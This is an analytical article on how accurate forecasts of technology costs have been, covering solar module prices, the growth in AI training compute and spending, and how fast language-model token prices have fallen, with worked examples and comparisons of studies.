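Many cost forecasts use prices, which also include the seller's profit. In log terms, the rate at which price falls is the sum of the rates at which cost and the ratio of price to cost fall. That ratio rises in a shortage, when buyers bid against each other, and collapses when sellers have built too much capacity and would rather cut prices than leave factories idle.

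In this invented example, cost falls a steady 10% a year while the market goes from normal to a shortage and then to a price war:

| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $73 | $53 |
| Price divided by cost | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| Price | $110 | $117 | $50 |

The price rises 2% a year for three years and then falls 24% a year, although nothing about the technology has changed. Someone who extended the 24% decline would forecast a price of $22 for year 9, 44% below what the product will then cost to make. If the ratio of price to cost returns to 1.10, the price will be $43.

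Over all six years the price falls 12% a year, much closer to the true 10%. A change in margins happens once, and its effect on the average rate shrinks as the record gets longer. In a record of two or three years, that effect can be larger than the effect of technical progress.

Shortages affect costs as well as margins, because a supplier's higher price raises its customers' costs. The polysilicon shortage raised module makers' costs, but the high price led polysilicon producers to expand quickly, which eventually ended the shortage. A forecaster who extends a price rise caused by a shortage assumes that no one will respond to the higher price.

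### Start dates and products

Kavlak and colleagues' three cost figures show how much a forecast depends on the period it is fitted to. Each row of the table shows Moore's law fitted to a different part of the same series, then extended from the 2012 cost of $1.08.

| Period fitted | Fall per year | Forecast for 2025, 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2001 | 8.9% | $0.32 |
| 2001–2012 | 11.4% | $0.22 |
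| 1980–2012 | 9.8% | $0.28 |

The apparent acceleration of solar progress in the second row could easily be chance. The first two log rates differ by 0.027, and the standard error of that difference is 0.056, given the volatility of 0.15 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar prices. All three forecasts were also well above the Chinese price in 2025, so choosing a different period would not have made the forecast accurate.

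The start date also affects explanations of the trend. A 2015 study by Pillai covered 2005 to 2012 and found that silicon contributed more to the fall in cost than Kavlak and colleagues found for 2001 to 2012. The studies used different methods, but Pillai's also began during the silicon shortage, when the price had more room to fall.

The choice of product or measure can matter more than the choice of dates. In the wartime data, labour per unit fell at an average log rate of 0.066 a month, while unit costs across a much wider range of products fell at 0.008. Most of the labour series were for aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and labour is only part of the cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also excluded the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, from their analysis of contract prices because its trend was so different, with prices rising. They disclosed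 this, but a reader who sees only the final learning rate can't tell what an analyst left out.

Wright's law also requires an assumption about how much was produced before the records begin. Suppose a factory's records start after 100 units and end at 1,000, and cost falls 30% in between. Cumulative production doubled 3.3 times, so the learning rate is 10%. If the industry had already made another 500 units elsewhere, the same fall took only 1.3 doublings and the learning rate is 24%. In their *Online Appendix* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assume that American factories had made twice as many trucks before the war as during it, but only a hundredth as many tanks. On those assumptions, wartime production multiplied cumulative truck production by 1.5 and cumulative tank production by about 100. Under a wide range of other assumptions, experience still lowered cost, but time could account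 for as much as about 70% of the fall.

### Signs to check in advance

A forecaster can check for most of these problems before the outcome is known:

- Compare expected production growth with growth during the period used for the fit. If they differ, make the forecast with both Wright's law and Moore's law. The gap between the results shows how much depends on whether production lowers cost.
- Fit the learning curve with and without a time trend. If the exponent changes a lot, the data can't separate experience from time.
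- Check whether the curve misses in the same direction year after year. In Nordhaus's productivity data, the correlation between one year's miss and the next was 0.89. Ordinary standard errors assume independent misses, so they would be much too small.
- Divide the cost into components and work out how far the largest ones could still fall. A trend that depends on one component is riskier than one with many sources.
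- Compare the price with the cost of production, and find out how busy the factories are. Prices below cost or idle factories suggest that some of the recent fall came from margins.
- Refit the trend from every reasonable start date and publish the range of rates.

A forecast that passes every check can still be far off. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a minimum width for the forecast's error range. The large hindcasts did not test whether the other checks identify bad forecasts in advance.

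After 2012, solar module prices fell about twice as fast as their long-run trend, though a forecaster that year might reasonably have expected slower progress. Materials were about two-thirds of the cost, yield was close to its maximum, and prices had recently been through a long plateau. These signs were a good reason to widen the range of the forecast, but a poor guide to whether it would be too high or too low.

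## How accurate were forecasts of AI computing power?

Forecasts of the computing power used to train AI models have missed by far more than forecasts of cost, and some were too high and others too low. If the trend OpenAI published in 2018 had continued, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much computation as the largest actual run with a published estimate. A slower trend published in 2022 gives a figure about 35 times too low. Forecasts of companies' spending on computing have been closer, but mostly too low.

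### Doubling every 3.4 months

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. For most systems, they counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

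Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made deep learning popular in 2012, took about 0.0058 of these. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, took 300,000 times as much, or about 1,740 petaflop/s-days (1.5 × 10^23 FLOP).

Extending the trend 93 months, from October 2017 to July 2025, gives 27.4 doublings and a forecast of 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast is about 50,000 times too high. OpenAI also described the trend as roughly tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, the forecast is 17,000 times too high, because even rounding the growth rate makes a large difference over so many doublings.

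Growth fell below the trend almost immediately. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute in 2020, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold between the two.

Amodei and Hernandez had warned that a past trend can't show how long it will last, but they also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop in the short term. They wrote that absolute limits were still far away, because the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if spending on hardware has to grow as fast as compute, going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or only about five years at their growth rate.

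### Two trends in the same data

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a larger dataset of 123 systems. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period OpenAI had studied, so OpenAI's estimate was reasonable for those years. But they thought the estimate combined two trends. Compute for ordinary systems had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. From late 2015, large companies also trained a few much larger systems, whose compute doubled only every 9.9 months. A single line fitted through both groups is too steep because the very large systems appear only near the end of the period.

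Their trend line for the largest systems reached 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022. Extended to July 2025, it gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1/35 of the estimate for Grok 4. Much of the error arose in the first 13 months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates, ten times the line's value for that month.

Sevilla and colleagues gave a 95% range of 7.7 to 17.1 months for the doubling time. Even the fastest doubling time in that range, 7.7 months, gives a forecast 16 times too low. The range reflects the difficulty of fitting a line to 16 systems with uncertain compute. It doesn't allow for the trend to change, so someone who used it as a forecast range would have been far too confident.

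They had cautioned that the slowdown might be noise. They had picked out the large systems by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold that matched. They also listed temporary causes, including the chip shortage, the difficulty of splitting one training run across many processors, and the possibility that companies were keeping their largest models secret.

From the same starting point, the 5.7-month doubling time for ordinary systems gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, about a quarter of the actual figure. The long-run rate for the whole field would therefore have given a better forecast than the recent rate for the largest systems. Similarly, the long-run trend in solar panel prices was a better guide during the polysilicon shortage than the plateau.

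### Five times a year

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would have multiplied by 43 over that period, reaching 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.7 times the estimate for Grok 4.

| Growth rate | Starting point | Forecast for July 2025, FLOP | Forecast divided by Grok 4 estimate |
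|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 50,000 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | Trend line for large systems, early 2022 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 0.03 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | Same | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.23 |
| Fivefold a year | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 |

The error in the last row is no larger than the uncertainty in the outcome, since Sevilla and colleagues expect most compute estimates to be accurate only within a factor of about two. But this is the easiest test in the table, because the horizon is short and Epoch AI fitted the rate to data that cover the same years. Epoch AI fits its trend to the top five models at any time, whereas the outcome in the table is for the single largest.

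A proper test would use models from 2026, but the leading closed models of that year, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have no published compute estimates. If the largest training run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

Such a run was at least possible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that around the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 40% of its peak, the run would take all of them about 73 days. OpenAI would have had to stop using the chips for anything else during that time, or wait for more chips.

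In another forecast, Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 models with training compute above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first in its dataset was Grok 3, from February 2025. The count includes only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so if companies keep disclosing less, it could fall short of the forecast even if they train as many large models as expected.

### The argument that nobody could pay

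Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned whether OpenAI's trend was affordable within two months of its publication. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, attached dates to the argument. They estimated that a petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on rented Google chips running at full speed. Their version of the trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, for a cost of more than $450 million. If that cost kept doubling every 3.4 months, one training run would pass:

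- the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022
- the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023
- the entire US GDP in June 2026

They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest.

Cheaper chips would have made little difference. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date when the cost reaches US GDP would move only to May 2027. Compute on this trend doubles 3.5 times a year, and the falling price would offset only half a doubling a year.

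Their fitted line runs through the middle of the data, so it starts well below AlphaGo Zero, the largest system. Extending it to July 2025 gives a forecast 900 times too high. Starting from AlphaGo Zero with the same growth rate gives one 50,000 times too high, so the choice of starting point changes the forecast more than fiftyfold.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last, and growth had already fallen below it when they wrote. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaflop/s-days that their trend line projected for its release date. They described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their own figure of 600,000-fold growth since AlexNet implies a doubling every 4.8 months. They acknowledged that a slowdown might have begun. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later publication from the same research centre, also describes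 slower growth in the largest training runs at the start of the 2020s.

They wrongly expected AI progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up compute. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in just over five years, doubling every 5.8 months. They showed that 11.5-fold annual growth would soon become unaffordable, but fourfold annual growth could continue for much longer before reaching the same limit. At the price of compute they assumed, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion to train, and newer chips made it cheaper than that. So they may still be right that no one would soon spend as much on a single model as on finding the Higgs boson.

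The same test is useful for the current trend. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute because chips are delivering more computing power per dollar. At that rate, if the largest run of mid-2025 cost $500 million, the largest run at the end of 2030 would cost about $490 billion. Epoch AI says its trends "appear set to continue through 2030", which on these assumptions would require someone to spend that much on a single training run.

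Companies can borrow or raise money for some of this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's construction plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed an analysis showing that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Some forecasters already expect slower growth. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal estimate on the forum LessWrong, gives a 2031 model only 11 times the pretraining compute of a 2028 model, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

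### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 is the better model but probably used less training compute. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then refine it in post-training, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the fall to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling up post-training.

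GPT-4.5 was also disappointing for a model with a very large pretraining run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. At that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but it used far less. A forecast based only on OpenAI's models would have been much too high, while a forecast of the largest training run by any company would have come closer, because xAI trained a bigger model than GPT-5. But the record for the largest run can only rise or stay flat, so tracking it would miss cutbacks at several companies as long as one kept going.

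Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Besides final training runs, this kind of spending covers experiments and models that companies never release. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 12% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its Hailuo video models, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. OpenAI's share was similar.

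A company that uses 12% of its computing power for its final training run could make that run about eight times larger without buying any chips by stopping all its other computing work, but it could do this only once. Like a change in profit margins, a change in how a company divides its computing power can make growth over a short period look much faster or slower than the underlying trend. Total compute is therefore probably safer to forecast than the size of the largest run.

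Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but no estimate of its training compute has been published, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

### Capital spending

Most of the money for AI computing comes from a few large technology companies, often called hyperscalers. Their forecasts of their own capital spending for 2025 were too low, even though they decide that spending themselves and usually forecast it less than a year ahead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, began the year planning to spend about $75 billion, and Meta planned $60–65 billion. By late October, they expected to spend $91–93 billion and $70–72 billion, according to Air Street Press. Comparing the midpoints of these ranges, Alphabet's first plan was 18% too low and Meta's was 12% too low.

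Estimates of 2026 spending have also risen. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion. After the companies reported first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July.

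Extending a simple trend has been at least as accurate so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscaler spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, or grown roughly 60–65% a year. Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026 by extending that trend, and first-quarter spending was on track to reach it. The comparison is loose because the totals may cover different companies, and the 2026 figures won't be final until the companies report their fourth quarter.

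### Computing capacity

New computing capacity has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have forecast 36-fold growth, nearly six times the actual growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

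The largest run can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely while new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, because the run's share of new capacity would double every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% within seven years.

Growth rates estimated from shorter records are more extreme. For example, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports on Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it develops with Google. The total computing power of those shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be 16-fold growth over a year. But the number of chips rose only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a move to a more powerful design, which won't happen every quarter.

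The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have grown from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.3 million by November 2026. The largest data centre that month, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. Only the last five months of this close match count as a forecast, because Epoch AI calculated the rate in June 2026.

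The seven-month trend looks harder to sustain over the next few years. It implies about 6 million H100-equivalents at the largest site by January 2028, but Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by then. Unless someone builds a larger site, growth in the largest site's computing power will slow.

### What the AI laboratories spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures Epoch AI published in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

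One forecast of compute spending in 2026 already looks too low. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running models. If Anthropic's quarterly spending grew at a steady fourfold annual rate, it would spend about $36 billion in 2026. Adding the $50 billion OpenAI committed gives $86 billion, so the April figure would be about a quarter too low. This assumes OpenAI spends what it committed, and some of the gap may come from the figures counting different things as compute.

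OpenAI's longer-range projection implied much slower growth in spending than it had seen recently. The company projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*. With $50 billion in 2026, that total allows growth of only 40–50% a year in 2027 and 2028. If spending instead kept tripling each year, it would reach $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028, so the trend for 2027 is already about twice what the projection implies.

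## How fast have token prices fallen?

The cost of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 each year, according to two studies that account for how many tokens each model uses. Across the whole market, quality-adjusted list prices per token fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A model's list price barely changes after launch, and the cost of running the best model available has risen. A forecaster therefore has to choose which of these trends to extend.

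### The cheapest model that reaches a score

A fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any model reaches a chosen benchmark score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that this kind of measure is finite only if the model can reach the score. Each price series therefore starts when a model first reaches the score, and that model is usually new and expensive.

In March 2025, Epoch AI published fixed-capability prices per token for six benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. These were the successive cheapest models that did at least as well:

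| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithms of these prices and found a 40-fold fall each year. The fall from GPT-4's price to Phi 4's works out to 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's. Neither rate describes a typical month, because more than four-fifths of the decline, in log terms, came in 11 weeks of early 2024. Over the following seven months, the price fell only 8%. The threshold is also low, since guessing would score 25%. Claude 3 Haiku only just qualified, with exactly 33%.

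Across the scores Epoch AI tested, the price of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest fall was for matching an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a programming test, where the price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. That estimate is based on four models released within seven months, whose prices fell about 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, so the annual figure of 900-fold extrapolates the other five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

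### Counting the tokens

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task if models use very different numbers of tokens. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can cost more per answer even if their price per token is low.

The price per token can also rise while the cost of a task falls. J.-S. Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost about three times as much.

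Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to run a whole benchmark. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always from the cheapest provider, and fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t + error

Here t is time in years. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the cost of reaching a given score.

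The main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The result for SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, looked similar but was much less certain because it came from only 19 models.

With every model included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed. The selection rule also explains part of the difference. It keeps an expensive model from early 2024 but excludes an equally expensive and equally good model from 2025, which steepens the trend. The rule is reasonable for a buyer who always picks the cheapest suitable model, but it exaggerates the price decline for everyone else.

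The rate of decline also varied with the score. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

### How much of the fall came from algorithms?

Token prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept lower margins, or because models need less computation. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they found that prices for these models still fell about threefold a year. They attribute this remaining decline to better algorithms, in which they include better training data.

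If chips also deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2023, a threefold annual fall becomes about 4.5-fold. If prices fell fivefold a year in total, lower margins and other causes would need to account for only a further fall of about 11% a year. If prices fell tenfold, the remainder would be equivalent to prices falling by more than half each year with no change in cost, which sellers could not keep up for long.

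The threefold figure is what remains after subtracting other estimates, so errors in those estimates affect it. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with an experimental study of energy efficiency, which found 3.1-fold gains from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If the 3.1-fold gain is the total for two years, the annual gain was only about 1.8-fold, and the two figures agree less closely than they appear to.

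### A 13-fold fall per year

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates how the cost of completing tasks has changed over a longer period. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, with data from 2023 onwards. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the tokens it used. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. At that rate, the cost after a year would be 7.9% of the original (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

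In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, 725 times cheaper. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, much faster than is typical in their data. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter on the games and 50–52% a quarter on mathematics, or about 7-fold to 19-fold a year.

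The speed also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost fell 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year), although the slowdown was clear in only three of them. If the log rate declined steadily in between, the cost would fall about 350-fold in two years, whereas extending the initial rate gives 5,600-fold. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a possible explanation from the researchers, who did not test it. They suggest that the first company to offer a new capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If this is right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and happens once for each new level of performance.

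Emberson and Roodman compare their result with DNA sequencing, which became 1.84 times cheaper each year from 2001 to 2025, and computing, which became 1.51 times cheaper each year from 1940 to 2001. They acknowledge that those series track the market prices of more uniform products, while theirs assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model. The AI record is also much shorter. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes prices falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands within five years. A 13-fold fall each year for three years compounds to about 2,200-fold, and the rest comes from extrapolating to years before 2023.

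All of these studies rely on benchmarks, so training aimed at a test can look like a real improvement. Denain considers Epoch AI's 2025 price study unusually vulnerable to this.

### Pricing the whole market

A fixed-capability price tracks one model at a time, the cheapest that reaches a given capability. To measure inflation, a statistical agency would need an index covering all the models on sale. Zhu (2026) built such an index in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 list prices for text and code models.

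A hedonic index needs a measure of quality, and no benchmark covers every model. Zhu therefore estimated a single capability number, θ, for each of 782 models from their scores on 64 benchmarks:

logit(score) = a(θ − d) + error

Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fixed the scale by setting a = 1 and d = 0 for GPQA Diamond, so under the equation a model with θ = 0 scores 50% on that test and a model with θ = 1 scores 73%. On an equally discriminating benchmark with d = 2, the second model would score 27%. Ten benchmarks with plenty of scores from both before and after July 2024 serve as anchors, which put old and new models on the same scale.

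Zhu then regressed the logarithm of price on capability and a marker for each month, using a 13-month window that moves forward a month at a time. The index change has two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

Adjusted for capability, token prices fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. That is a fall in log price of 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The average log list price per token of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year, but their average capability rose 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. Across the windows, a model one standard deviation more capable typically had a log price 0.56 higher, so the improvement was worth about 1.46 × 0.56/1.5 = 0.55 a year. Valuing it window by window gives 0.58, and 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

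Zhu's matched-model index, which tracks each listing's price over time, fell only 0.07 a year. Sellers mostly kept the prices of existing products unchanged and offered better value through new ones, as Intel did with its processors after 2004.

The hedonic index therefore fell in steps. It dropped 14% in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, 10% in May with GPT-4.1 mini and nano, and 21% in September with GPT-5 mini and nano. Price changes on models already in the data contributed almost nothing in those months. Starting the calculation in February instead of January leaves out the first step and lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

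The index's seven monthly changes from January to July 2026 add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At the average rate it would have fallen 0.30, which is outside that interval. But the interval only accounts for which listings happened to be in the data, not for how irregularly important models arrive. Seven months without a large fall could be a real slowdown or just a gap between launches.

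The earlier version of Zhu's study reported a much faster fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. The data had to show a fall of about 32% in August alone to move the average that far. Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies, and the two sources listed different models. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero.

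### Do the benchmarks measure real progress?

If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, newer models may score better on it than their ability warrants. Zhu tested whether models from different years scored differently on each anchor despite having the same estimated capability. They did on six of the nine anchors that the test could cover. Such leaks could explain the differences, but so could other ways in which models from different years differ.

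Removing those six anchors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. The price trend changed considerably more, as the table shows. The three rows use different methods of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates, and each entry gives the annual fall in log price with its 95% interval.

| Treatment of capability | All ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
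|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Statistical correction for error | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu chose the first row in advance. That row probably understates the fall in price when all ten anchors are used, because random draws that ignore price weaken the apparent link between capability and price. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct.

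The ranking can stay the same while the trend halves because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. Without the suspect anchors, the models on sale still improved by about 1.5 standard deviations. But each standard deviation was associated with a much smaller difference in price, so the same improvement implied a smaller fall in price at constant quality. Two of the three intervals in the last column include zero, so the evidence for any such fall depends partly on benchmarks that may be contaminated.

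Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a standard set of tests. Two versions of this index rose, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year, and a third fell by 0.48, but the interval around each estimate included zero. Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so this result doesn't contradict their 13-fold fall.

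Zhu reports that a similar market-wide index from the OECD fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is 0.88 a year in logs. The OECD index covers an earlier period and also includes models for purposes other than text and code.

### Tiers defined by price

In March 2026, Du sorted models into tiers by price and fitted a half-life to each tier. This method is flawed because a model changes tier when it gets cheaper.

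Suppose five models cost $8, $4, $2, $1 and $0.50 per million tokens, and every price halves in a year. The boundary between the premium and budget tiers is $1.50. The premium tier starts with the first three models, at a geometric mean of $4. A year later the third model costs $1 and has moved to the budget tier, so the premium tier has two models, at $4 and $2, with a mean of $2.83. The budget tier's mean falls only from $0.71 to $0.50, because the added model costs more than the two already there. Each tier's average falls 29%, which implies that prices halve every two years, when they actually halved in one.

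New models could make the error larger or smaller, depending on their launch prices. Grouping models by benchmark score or launch price would keep each model in the same tier when its price changed.

### The estimates side by side

The annual factor in this table is how many times cheaper the product became each year.

| Study and measure | Period | Annual factor | Log rate | What the range covers |
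|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token at a fixed score | Late 2021 to early 2025, varying by score | 9–900 | 2.2–6.8 | Different scores |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10 | 1.6–2.3 | Different benchmarks |
| Emberson and Roodman, cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 (7–19) | 2.6 (2.0–2.9) | Games and mathematics |
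| OECD, market-wide index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 | 0.88 | Single estimate |
| Zhu, hedonic index per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.1–2.4) | 0.51 (0.11–0.89) | 95% interval |
| Zhu, matched-model index per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 | 0.07 | Single estimate |
| Zhu, hedonic index per completed task | Various, April 2025 to July 2026 | No established change | −0.79 to 0.48 | Three versions of the index |

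Fixed-capability studies and market-wide indexes show different price declines partly because they average different prices. When a cheaper new model reaches a given score, the fixed-capability price drops at once to that model's price. A market-wide index moves less, because the new model is one listing among hundreds and most of the others cost the same as before.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. The lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year among those above the 75th percentile. Many models had already met these standards when the period began. The slow rates therefore fit with the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found in their lowest range of scores, and with Emberson and Roodman's finding that costs fall more slowly as a capability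 ages.

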